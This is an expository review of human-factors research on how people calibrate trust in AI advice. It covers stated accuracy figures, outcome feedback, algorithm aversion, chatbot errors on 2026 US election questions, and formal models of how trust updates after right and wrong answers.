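### What a stated accuracy tells the user

A stated accuracy of 90% means that the system answered nine in ten questions correctly on some set of test questions. A user who takes this as a 90% chance that the next answer is right has to assume that the next question is like the test questions and that the developer hasn't changed the system since the test. The 90% estimate also only holds if the user has no other clue to how hard the next question is.

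An accuracy figure is also less reliable when it comes from a small test. If a system's true accuracy is 90%, a test of 500 questions will usually give a result within about 3 percentage points of that, while a test of 20 questions can be off by 13.

### Whether people act on the figure

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) used the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later adopted. In experiment 1, 1,994 crowd workers predicted the outcomes of 40 dates, each time before and after seeing a model's prediction. One group was told nothing about the model's accuracy. Each of the others was told that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set. The researchers had built four models for which these figures were true and picked dates on which all four made the same predictions, so any difference between the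 groups came from the figure alone.

Over the first 20 dates, people followed the model more often when the accuracy figure was high. The figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. Small differences in the figure had little effect. People told 90% or 95% behaved alike, and people told 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

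He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) summarise these results in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. People who were given no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with the model about 75% of the time, and people who were told it was 90% or 95% accurate agreed about 80% of the time. That is a small response to a high figure, given that fewer than 4% of participants performed as well as the model on their own.

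He and colleagues suspected that people don't fully grasp what an accuracy percentage means. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications with advice from an AI system. One group saw only the advice, a second also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read the figure with a comparison to the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

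Neither the figure nor the comparisons changed how much people relied on the system. Participants who saw no figure got 54% of the loans right, those who saw the figure alone got 55%, and those who also saw a comparison got 48%, which was significantly worse. The system was right on seven of the ten loans, so each group would have done better on average by following it. Skill with numbers made no difference either. A second experiment, in which 248 people each saw several comparisons, also found no improvement.

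The choice of 75% may explain part of this. It is close to the 60% and 70% that had no effect in Yin and colleagues' experiment, and perhaps to what people assume about an unfamiliar system anyway. He and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants overestimated their own skill at judging loans. Someone who expects to be right 80% of the time has no reason to follow a system that is right 75% of the time, even if they fully understand the percentage. Their explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the results.

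#### True and false figures

In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) gave some participants a false accuracy figure to separate its effect from that of the AI's actual accuracy. People judged whether photographs showed real or computer-generated faces, with an AI's verdict above each image. The AI was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Four new groups of 50 also read a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, which was true for two groups and false for the other two.

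| AI's real accuracy | Accuracy participants read | Agreement with the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | None | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 65.2% |

Reading 90% instead of 60% raised agreement by 3 or 4 percentage points. With groups this small, such differences could be due to chance.

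The AI's real accuracy seemed to matter more, adding about 6 points to agreement regardless of the figure people had read. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people can sense how good an AI is. But a person who does better than chance will agree more often with a more accurate AI even if they ignore it. Participants were right about 56% of the time without help. Someone with that accuracy whose answers were independent of the AI's would agree with the 60% version on 51% of images and with the 90% version on 55%, which could explain more than half of the 6-point difference. The experiment can't show whether participants sensed the AI's accuracy, because they saw its verdict before giving any answer of their own.

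Falsely telling participants that the weaker AI was 90% accurate did little harm, because even that AI did slightly better than most of them. Disbelieving the true figure did much more harm. People correctly told that the AI was right 90% of the time scored 65%, though they could have scored 90% by copying its answers.

### When experience contradicts the figure

Users who have both a stated accuracy figure and some experience of their own must decide how much weight to give each. Halfway through experiment 1, Yin and colleagues showed every participant their own accuracy and the model's accuracy on the first 20 dates. The model had been right on 16 of them (80%). The figure stated earlier still affected behaviour on the remaining dates, but it now accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching.

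An ideal reasoner who took the 20 dates as a fair sample would have stayed much closer to the stated figure. The researchers had tested each model on 500 people. Someone who knew this could combine the two records, which would change a stated 90% to (450 + 16) / 520, or 89.6%, and a stated 60% to 60.8%. Sixteen right answers out of 20 is also unsurprising for a model with 90% accuracy, which would get 16 or fewer right about one time in eight.

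Users should respond differently when their own results conflict more sharply with the stated figure. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer questions right out of 20 only about once in 17,000 sets of 20. A user who sees 11 out of 20 should conclude that the stated figure doesn't apply to these questions and rely mainly on the observed result. The same applies if a model with a stated accuracy of 60% gets all 20 right, which would happen by chance about once in 27,000 sets.

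Experiment 2 tested conflicts of this size. The 757 participants were told the model was 60% or 90% accurate, then saw it get either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. Among those who saw 55%, the stated figure no longer had a detectable effect on how much they followed the model. Among those who saw 100%, people who had been told 60% still followed the model less than people who had been told 90%. Seeing the model's performance seems to have offset a high stated figure more completely than a low one.

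The evidence for this asymmetry is not decisive. In experiment 3, with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues used stated figures of 50% and 90%, a wider gap than before. The stated figure then affected reliance even after participants had seen the model get only 55% right. The observed accuracy also affected reliance, whichever figure people had heard.

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found a similar asymmetry with 1,224 crowd workers on the same task. They varied the stated accuracy (60% or 90%) and the observed accuracy on the first 20 dates (55% or 95%). They also showed a confidence score with every prediction, always below 0.8 for half the groups and always above 0.8 for the rest. The table gives the effects on the last 20 dates, in standard deviations.

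| What participants did or reported | Stated accuracy, 90% against 60% | Observed accuracy, 95% against 55% | Confidence scores, high against low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that each prediction was right | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.15 | 0.35 | No reliable effect |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.19 | 0.75 | No reliable effect |
| Trust rating at the end | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 | No reliable effect |

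Observed accuracy had the largest effect on behaviour. The two observed accuracies were 40 percentage points apart and the stated ones only 30, which slightly favours observed accuracy in the comparison, but its effect on switching per point was still about three times that of stated accuracy. A higher stated accuracy increased switching mainly when observed accuracy was also high.

Confidence scores changed people's stated estimates of the chance that a prediction was right, but not how often they followed the predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants used the score as a starting point for their own estimate, since both were numbers between 0 and 1. They compared models with generally high and generally low scores, so the results don't show whether people used the scores to choose which individual predictions to follow.

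A stated accuracy figure may change beliefs only slightly. In the earlier part of this experiment, before participants had seen any results, hearing 90% instead of 60% raised their average estimate of the chance that a prediction was right by 2.7 percentage points in the groups with the less accurate model. Participants may have been partly right to discount the figure, because the confidence scores gave more specific information about each prediction, but the response was still very small for a 30-point difference.

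#### Comparing the model with oneself

Seeing a model's results can lead users to rely on it more, even when its observed accuracy is below the stated figure. In Yin and colleagues' experiment 1, every group agreed with the model more often after the results screen than before it, including people who had been told the model was 95% accurate and then learned that it had got 80% right. If they had compared the observed accuracy with the stated one, they should have relied on the model less.

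Yin and colleagues think people instead compared the model's accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model, so the screen showed nearly everyone that the model was more accurate than they were. This explanation came from an exploratory analysis. Because every participant saw the screen, some of the increase may reflect growing familiarity with the task.

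The one exception was a group in experiment 2 who were told the model was 90% accurate, saw it get 55% right, and had done worse than that themselves. They did not follow the model significantly more afterwards, although it was still more accurate than they were. People may be reluctant to use a system that would help them if it performs worse than they were told it would.

### What one figure leaves out

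A single accuracy figure doesn't show which answers are wrong, but it can still help users who know when their own answers are good. Suppose a user feels sure about half the questions and gets 90% of those right, but guesses between two options on the other half. An AI is right 80% of the time on both halves. The user gets 70% right alone and 80% by always following the AI. If they keep the answers they feel sure of and follow the AI on the rest, they get (90 + 80) / 2 = 85%.

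A user who is told that an AI is 80% accurate can use that figure as a threshold, following the AI when their own chance of being right is below 80%. The figure is the same for every question, so the user alone must judge on which questions their own chance is lower.

The rule can also backfire. Suppose the AI and the user do well on the same questions, and the AI is right on 95% of those the user feels sure about and 65% of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, so the user follows the same rule and gets (90 + 65) / 2 = 77.5% right, whereas always following the AI would have given 80%. The user cannot tell from the overall figure which situation they are in.

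Two systems with the same accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. Knocton and colleagues' detector had two settings, each of which was right on 83 of 100 images. Half the images contained a mine. The researchers' counts of errors show how much the meaning of an alarm changed between the settings:

| Setting | False alarms (50 images without mines) | Missed mines (50 images with mines) | Right when it signals a mine | Right when it signals nothing |
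|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms | 6 | 11 | 39 of 45 (87%) | 44 of 55 (80%) |
| More alarms | 12 | 5 | 45 of 57 (79%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

A user who knows only that the detector is 83% accurate would treat its alarms and silences the same way in both settings. A user with the full breakdown could check alarms more carefully in one setting and silences more carefully in the other.

Participants in the informed group heard the false-alarm rate, 12% or 24%, but not the rate of missed mines, so they couldn't work out how much to trust an alarm. The script also described the false-alarm rate as a share of all images, when it was a share of images without mines, which made false alarms sound twice as common as they were.

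Without disclosure, participants reported mines more readily when the detector gave more alarms. Disclosure largely removed this effect, but it did not make participants better at telling mines from harmless objects. They got 81% or 82% of the images right with the detector and, after some practice, 84% without it, so they had little to gain from relying on it more appropriately.

### When the user's questions differ from the test questions

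Because overall accuracy depends on the mixture of questions, a user whose mixture differs from the test's will see a different accuracy, even if the system does exactly as well on each kind as before:

accuracy for this user = sum over kinds of (share of the user's questions × accuracy on that kind)

A breakdown of accuracy by kind of question would let users recalculate the overall figure for their own mix of questions, but it wouldn't help if the test had no questions like theirs.

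Questions about voting are a good example. *AI and Elections*, by the pro-democracy group States United, explains that American registration deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places vary by state, county and precinct, and change with every election. The scores developers publish for new models come mostly from tests of mathematics, programming and expert knowledge, whose answers are the same everywhere and rarely change, so a model can do very well on these tests and still give a voter an outdated deadline.

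Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on real voters' questions. McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, and accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings that NPR reported.

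A Claude user could not have learned this from general benchmark scores. All three chatbots run on models that do well on hard reasoning tests, but those tests don't measure whether a chatbot finds a county election office's current page.

A figure for "accuracy on elections" would be an improvement, but it would still depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as an error. Several groups tested chatbots on elections in 2026, with very different results:

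- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general voting questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Only 12% could have seriously misled a voter.
- Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.
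- Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, described a Washington Post test with addresses in every American county. The chatbots failed to give the congressional district 48% of the time.

Chatbots did much better on a related topic. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states. A user who concluded from this that chatbots are reliable on politics would put too much trust in their answers about voter registration deadlines.

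### The case for giving a figure anyway

Even a crude average can help a user whose starting belief is badly wrong. Suppose a user is right 75% of the time alone and believes that a chatbot is right 90% of the time, when it is right only 60% of the time on questions like theirs. Given an accurate figure, they would rely on their own answers instead of the chatbot's and gain 15 points. A user who already believed that the chatbot was right 65% of the time would gain nothing from the figure, because they would already be relying on their own answers. The figure helps when it changes the user's mind about whether the chatbot is more accurate than they are.

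Some evidence suggests that an accuracy figure can change how users judge a model and how much they rely on it. Lu and Yin's participants judged a model by how often it agreed with them until they learned its accuracy. Yin and colleagues' participants relied more on a model with a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% than on one with no figure.

It is less clear that a low figure reduces trust. Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in language models starts high, so the figure chatbot users most need will often be lower than they expect. But in Yin and colleagues' experiment, people who were told the model was 60% accurate relied on it about as much as people who were told no figure. Participants may have expected no better from a model that predicts romantic interest. None of these experiments on stated accuracy used a chatbot, so they don't show how a low figure would affect someone who already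 trusts one.

Users also need to know their own accuracy before they can decide whether 75% or 90% is good enough to follow. Yin and colleagues suggest that people measure it by answering some questions themselves before they start using a model. This works only if someone tells them which answers they got right.

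## Showing after each answer whether the AI was right

Outcome feedback shows users after each answer whether the AI was right. They can then count how often it is right on their own questions, and often compare its results with theirs, instead of having to accept an accuracy figure that someone else calculated.

### Three facts that a verdict can reveal

A message after an answer can tell the user whether the AI was right, whether the user was right, or what the right answer was. On a question with two options these amount to the same thing, because a user who has seen both answers can work out the other two facts from any one of them. With more options they come apart. Suppose a question has four options, the user picks B and the AI picks C:

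| Message | What the user learns about the AI | What the user learns about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI was wrong" | It was wrong | Nothing certain, since B, A or D could be right |
| "Your answer was wrong" | Nothing certain, since C, A or D could be right | They were wrong |
| "The answer is D" | It was wrong | They were wrong |

Telling users whether the AI was right lets them estimate its accuracy. They also need to know whether their own answers were right to judge which of the two is right more often. Showing the correct answer also gives them a chance to learn the subject. After seeing enough correct answers, users may get better at the task and need the AI less, so a rise in accuracy after this kind of feedback doesn't prove that their trust has improved.

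Feedback on a single answer is harder to interpret when the answer is a probability. If an AI gives a couple a 72% chance of a second date and they never meet again, the forecast may still have been good, since this should happen 28% of the time. Only a long run of outcomes can show whether such forecasts are reliable.

### Feedback compared with explanations

Many researchers have hoped that explaining an AI's predictions would make people trust it. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations with outcome feedback in two experiments with 1,511 online workers. Participants read about 12 couples who had met at speed-dating events, the first two for practice, and estimated the chance that each would go on a second date. They then went through the same couples again, saw the AI's estimate for each and could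 revise their own. The AI was right about 79% of the time on couples outside its training data.

The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups. Two groups saw no explanation, two saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall, and two saw a chart of the factors behind each prediction. In each pair, one group learned after every revision whether the couple had gone on a second date. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

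| Effect | Experiment 1 (800 people) | Experiment 2 (711 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback on weight of advice | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| Overall explanation on weight of advice | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
| Explanation of each prediction on weight of advice | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |
| Outcome feedback on size of error | −0.16 (−0.27 to −0.06) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.06) |

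Feedback made people move further towards the AI's estimates in both experiments. Explanations had smaller effects, and the only significant one in experiment 1 disappeared when the researchers changed which cases they excluded. They left out cases where the participant and the AI had started less than 15 percentage points apart, because small moves in those cases produce extreme values. Combining feedback with explanations had no detectable extra benefit or harm.

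Feedback reduced errors significantly only in experiment 1, but the two experiments' estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Another possible reason is that people in experiment 1 saw a score for themselves and a score for the AI after each couple, while people in experiment 2 saw only the outcome.

The accuracy result also depends on how one measures accuracy. Feedback reduced the average error in both experiments under the narrower exclusion rule that Ahn and colleagues had preregistered, which dropped only cases less than 5 points apart. But it had no significant effect in either experiment on squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily, and the pooled estimate was almost exactly zero. Squared error determined participants' bonuses.

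### Overshooting and moving away from the advice

The weight of advice is usually a number between 0 and 1. Ahn and colleagues kept the sign of each movement, which allows values outside that range. A value above 1 means that the user went past the AI's estimate (overshooting), and a value below 0 means that the user moved in the opposite direction (contradicting). Suppose a user first gives a couple a 40% chance of a second date and the AI says 60%:

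| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Error if they meet again | Error if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (40 − 50) / (40 − 60) = 0.5 | 50 points | 50 points |
| 60% | (40 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 1 | 40 points | 60 points |
| 70% (overshooting) | (40 − 70) / (40 − 60) = 1.5 | 30 points | 70 points |
| 30% (contradicting) | (40 − 30) / (40 − 60) = −0.5 | 70 points | 30 points |

Feedback increased overshooting from 8.48% of cases to 21.34%, and contradicting from 3.17% to 6.57%. The average weight can completely hide these increases. For example, one user who overshoots with a weight of 1.5 and another who contradicts with a weight of −0.5 average 0.5, the same as two users who each move halfway.

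Ahn and colleagues interpret overshooting as too much trust in the AI and contradicting as too little, but the design allows another interpretation. Participants made all their first estimates before they saw any outcomes. By the time they revised them, those with feedback had learned something about speed dating as well as about the AI. The user who began at 40% might now say 10% on their own, if earlier outcomes have persuaded them that couples like this rarely meet again. If they then see the AI's 60% and move halfway toward it, they settle on 35%. The formula compares this with their original 40% and gives a weight of −0.25, so the user counts as contradicting the AI even though its advice raised their estimate.

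### Why more trust brought little more accuracy

Ahn and colleagues attribute the small gain in accuracy to these extreme responses. People who received feedback made more estimates that were very close to the outcome, but also more that were very far from it, and the large errors offset much of the benefit.

That can't be the whole explanation, because moderate overshooting seems to have helped on the researchers' main measure. The average benefit of revising grew with the weight of advice until the weight reached about 2, which means moving twice the distance to the AI's estimate, and then fell. The measure itself partly explains this. If a couple really has a 75% chance of a second date, someone who says 75% will be off by 37.5 points on average, while someone who says 100% will be off by only 25. The bonus formula rewarded the honest answer, paying an expected 41 cents for saying 75%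 and 37.5 cents for saying 100%. Overshooting could therefore lower both people's average error and their pay.

A simpler reason is that the weight of advice measures how far people move towards the AI's answer, not whether they should. Suppose a user starts 20 points from the AI on each of ten couples, and moving towards the AI helps for six of them and hurts for four. A user who always goes halfway gains 10 points six times and loses 10 points four times, an average gain of 2 points per couple. Always going the whole way doubles the weight of advice from 0.5 to 1, but raises the average gain by only 2 points, to 4. A user who could go all the way for the six and stay put for the four would gain 12 points per couple, with an average weight of 0.6.

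Ahn and colleagues chose the measure to separate people's willingness to follow the AI from the AI's own accuracy. They point out that it may be impossible to tell in advance which predictions of a 90% accurate model will fail. If so, following it every time may be the best a user can do. But reporting the weight separately for helpful and harmful advice would have shown whether feedback helped people learn which predictions to follow.

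### How people react to a mistake they have seen

In an exploratory analysis by Ahn and colleagues, people who saw outcomes gave the AI's advice less weight on the next couple they judged if following it had just made their estimate worse. Their next errors also tended to be larger. Neither pattern was reliable among people who saw no outcomes.

People lost more trust in the AI the more closely they had followed its bad advice, although the mistake is equally good evidence about the AI for someone who ignored the advice. Being misled may hurt more than just seeing the AI make a mistake. But people who followed the advice closely may also have trusted the AI more to begin with, and so had more trust to lose.

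The best-known work on this reaction is older and used simple statistical models. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people. In Study 1, 361 people used application files to forecast business students' percentile ranks among their classmates. Before the paid round, some people saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

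In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, including in one study where the alternative was another participant. Yet the model did better than people in every study. Human errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student forecasts, and 90% to 97% larger on a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. In the first airline study, that last difference could have been due to chance, but a repeat with 1,036 people confirmed it.

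#### What their beliefs show

The choice was a mistake that cost participants money, but the data on beliefs suggest that much of their loss of trust was not a mistake. In Study 1, people earned a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, so the average bonuses show how often the model and the participants came that close.

| What participants had seen | Believed hit rate of the model | Believed hit rate of their own forecasts |
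|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual hit rate | 18% | 14% |

Every group overestimated the model. Seeing its results brought people's estimates closer to the truth, but those who had watched it fail still rated it too highly. The model's forecasts of students missed by about 23 percentiles on average. That is only slightly better than placing every student in the middle of the class, which would miss by about 25 if the students were evenly spread.

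People who saw only the model's results stopped overestimating the model but still overestimated themselves. They expected to do slightly better than the model, when in fact they would do worse. An ideal reasoner might have inferred from the model's results that the task was hard for everyone. Participants did so to some extent, but not enough to get the comparison right. Showing people only whether the AI was right can therefore make their trust in it more accurate but still lead them to make worse decisions.

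People who saw both sets of results still ranked the model above themselves on average, so their problem was failing to act on that belief. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and in the human chose the human, particularly after they had seen the model perform. A wish to rely on oneself can't fully explain this, because the same pattern appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger.

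Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a person's. They cite confidence ratings, which fell for the model in every study that tested this but fell reliably for the human in only one. The numerical estimates fit this account less well. In the large airline study, people who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to place 17. Those who had seen the model's results expected it to place 15, and those who had seen their own expected to place 8. Both estimates were lower by about half but still far too high, as the model actually placed 6 and people placed 2.

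In the same study, people's estimates of the model's average error did become too pessimistic. The model was off by about 4.4 places on average. People who had seen no results guessed 5.1, and people who had seen both sets guessed 6.5. The same experience moved one belief towards the truth and another away from it, and a single rating of "confidence" can't distinguish these changes.

### Later findings for and against

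Other work supports the basic result. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2017 study by Prahl and Van Swol, in which people relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even though it did better than human judgment. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites evidence that people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms and are quicker to lose trust in them after errors, whether serious or minor.

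*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This can be reconciled with the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, which appeared in participants who had watched the model make mistakes. Participants in their studies who had seen no results were also more confident in the model than in the human.

Ahn and colleagues' main result is harder to reconcile with algorithm aversion, because the people in their study who saw outcomes followed the AI more. One difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues made people hand over the whole decision or none of it, while Ahn and colleagues let them adjust each estimate as they liked. That may matter a good deal, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst and the same colleagues, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its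 forecasts even slightly.

The other difference is how accurate the systems looked. The model that forecast students' ranks missed the 5-percentile target more than four times out of five, while the speed-dating AI was on the right side about four times out of five. A participant with middling expectations would have found the first disappointing and the second fairly good. Similarly, in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who saw outcomes relied more on a consistently right adviser than on a consistently wrong one.

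People lose trust in humans as well as machines after visible errors. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some groups overlooked an invalid course. The adviser or an AI assistant always caught the mistake, so every final schedule was correct. People still trusted the adviser less after an error, and they didn't trust the AI significantly more for correcting it. The six groups had only about 26 people each, so the study could have missed a modest gain in trust. People may also have expected the AI to catch such errors, and so learned little from its success.

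### Trust and surprise

These results suggest that trust responds less to an AI's accuracy than to the gap between what people see and what they expected. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) used computational modelling in a deepfake-detection experiment to show that people's willingness to agree with an AI changed during the task, in line with their expectations of its ability. *Learning to Trust* (2026) formalises this idea as a learning rule with separate rates for right and wrong answers.

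If this is correct, a record of 80% accuracy should lower the trust of someone who expected 95% and raise the trust of someone who expected 60%. It would also explain why a mistake can greatly reduce trust in a system that people think is nearly perfect. Trust also depends on how people compare the AI with themselves, which is probably why Yin and colleagues' participants increased their reliance on a model even after it had fallen short of its stated accuracy.

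### Overreaction or justified correction

A sharp fall in trust after one mistake can be rational and need not reflect a bias against machines. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI is right 95% of the time and a 20% chance that it is right only 60% of the time. The user then expects it to be right on 88% of questions. The weaker system is eight times as likely to make a mistake, so after one wrong answer the chance that the user has the weaker system rises from 20% to 67%, and the expected accuracy falls to 72%. A right answer would have raised the expected accuracy only to 90%.

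The same fall would be an overreaction in someone with better evidence. A user who knows that the AI got 880 of 1,000 similar questions right should lower their estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point after one more error. Whether a fall is an overreaction therefore depends on both how high the user's starting estimate was and how firmly they held it, and most studies measure neither.

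An experiment could test whether people who lose trust in an AI after an error are correcting an inflated belief or overreacting. Researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would learn that the AI had been right on 88% of 1,000 test questions, the second that it had been right on 88% of 25, and the third would learn nothing about its record. Everyone would then see the same sequence of right and wrong answers, and would estimate the AI's accuracy and their own before and after learning whether each answer was right. If people are correcting an inflated belief, the first group's estimates should barely change, and the third group's should end up near the accuracy they observed. If people overreact, even the first group's estimates will fall well below 88% after an error. Telling half the participants that the same answers came from a person would show whether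 the reaction is specific to machines.

Researchers would also have to record whether people then follow the AI, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could overestimate the model and still refuse to use it. Those studies compared the average beliefs of different groups, so they can't show how much any one person's estimate changed after a mistake.

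## How people turn a run of right and wrong answers into a belief about reliability

To see how much one mistake changes a person's trust, researchers have to ask the person to estimate the AI's reliability after every answer. They usually compare the changes in these estimates with those of an ideal learner, who assumes that the AI has a fixed chance of being right and uses the rules of probability to estimate that chance.

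### The ideal learner

When outcomes are simply right or wrong, the ideal learner follows the Beta-Bernoulli rule. "Bernoulli" refers to outcomes with only two possible values, and "beta" to the curve that describes how unsure the learner is. In practice the rule is just counting. The learner treats the starting belief as if it came from S earlier answers, and adds the new answers to those:

belief = (S × starting belief + right answers) / (S + right answers + wrong answers)

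Suppose a user starts out believing that an AI is right 70% of the time, and gives that belief the weight of ten answers, as if they had already seen seven right and three wrong. They then see eight right answers and two wrong ones. Their new belief is (7 + 8) / (10 + 10), or 75%. This is only halfway from 70% to the 80% they just saw, because the starting belief counts for as much as the ten new answers. If the starting belief had the weight of two answers, the new belief would be 78%, and with the weight of a hundred it would be 71%.

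The same rule gives the effect of a single answer:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (S + answers seen, including this one)

A right answer counts as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. If the first answer is right, the user's estimate of reliability rises from 70% to 72.7%. If it is wrong, the estimate falls to 63.6%. The wrong answer has more effect because the user expected a right one. Each answer changes the estimate less as the evidence builds up, and after 100 answers no single outcome can move this user's estimate by one percentage point. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect the final estimate.

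An ideal learner's belief will therefore usually differ from the accuracy they have observed. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, people made loan decisions with advice. Those who had seen only correct recommendations put the adviser's reliability at 86% on average, and those who had seen a failure put it at 83%. The paper treats the first figure as an underestimate because the record was perfect. But someone who starts out believing the adviser is 70% reliable, and gives that belief the weight of ten answers, should estimate 85% after seeing ten right answers in a row.

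### How many answers it takes

How long would a user need to find out whether an AI is right 90% of the time or only 80%? Suppose they assume 80% unless the record shows otherwise. They accept a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the AI is better than that, and want an 80% chance of noticing if it really is right 90% of the time. The normal approximation gives the number of answers they need to check:

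n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 83

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The square roots measure how much single outcomes vary. By the same formula, telling 90% accuracy from 60% takes about 13 answers, while telling 95% from 90% takes about 184.

Few casual users check 83 answers of the same kind, and few experiments show participants that many. Yin and colleagues' participants saw the results of 20 predictions before the test, and Ahn and colleagues' participants saw 12. Researchers compensate by testing differences much larger than those between most AI products.

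A user who knows that an AI is right either 80% or 90% of the time, and thinks the two equally likely, can update that belief after each answer. A right answer multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, and a wrong one halves them, so it takes about six right answers to offset one wrong one. Nine right answers out of ten, the average result for a 90% accurate AI, raise the probability that the user has the 90% accurate AI from 50% to only 59%.

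People are also slow to notice a decline in reliability. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses data from 60 people over windows of 20 to 100 trials. The longer people watched, the smaller the drop in reliability needed for a 50% chance that they would report a failure.

### Rival accounts of real learners

Hardly anyone keeps a count of right and wrong answers in their head. Psychologists have proposed several simpler rules people might follow instead, and the rules differ in how each outcome would change a person's belief about reliability.

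#### The delta rule

The delta rule takes its name from the difference between what happened and what the person expected:

new belief = old belief + learning rate × (outcome − old belief)

Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, a user's belief of 70% rises to 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 73% after a right answer and falls to 70 − 0.1 × 70 = 63% after a wrong one. These steps are almost the same as the ideal learner's first steps, but they don't shrink with experience. After 100 answers, one mistake still lowers a belief of 90% by 9 points, whereas the ideal learner in the earlier example would lower it by less than one.

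A person who learns this way ends up with a weighted average of past outcomes in which recent ones count most, which is called a recency effect. At a learning rate of 0.1, the latest answer has 10% of the weight and the answer ten places earlier has about 3.5%. When the AI's accuracy is constant, this gives older answers too little weight. If an AI is always right 80% of the time, the belief of a user with this learning rate will keep moving above and below 80%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. But favoring recent answers also lets the user adapt fairly quickly if the AI gets better or worse.

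#### Two speeds

In the two-speed version, which psychologists call a two-kernel delta rule, a person keeps one estimate that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. They normally report the slow one, but they switch to the fast one if the two differ too much, which suggests that something has changed.

Suppose the slow and fast estimates both start at 80%, their learning rates are 0.03 and 0.38, and the person reports the slow estimate unless the gap exceeds 35 points. A wrong answer lowers the slow estimate to 78% and the fast one to 50%, a gap of 28 points, so the person reports 78%. A second wrong answer lowers them to 75% and 31%, and the person now reports 31%. If the next answer is right, the estimates rise to 76% and 57%, a gap of 19 points, and the person reports 76%. Someone following this rule would seem to barely react to one error, lose much of their trust after a second,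 and regain almost all of it after one right answer.

#### Memories and breakdowns

People might also judge an AI by whatever example comes to mind. In the simplest memory-sampling account, a person recalls one past outcome, most likely a recent one, and bases the estimate on it. Averaged over many judgements, these estimates match the delta rule's, but individual estimates vary much more. In another version, the person recalls either the last outcome or the average of all of them. In a third, called contingent sampling, they look for earlier times when the same few outcomes had just occurred, and expect whatever came next then.

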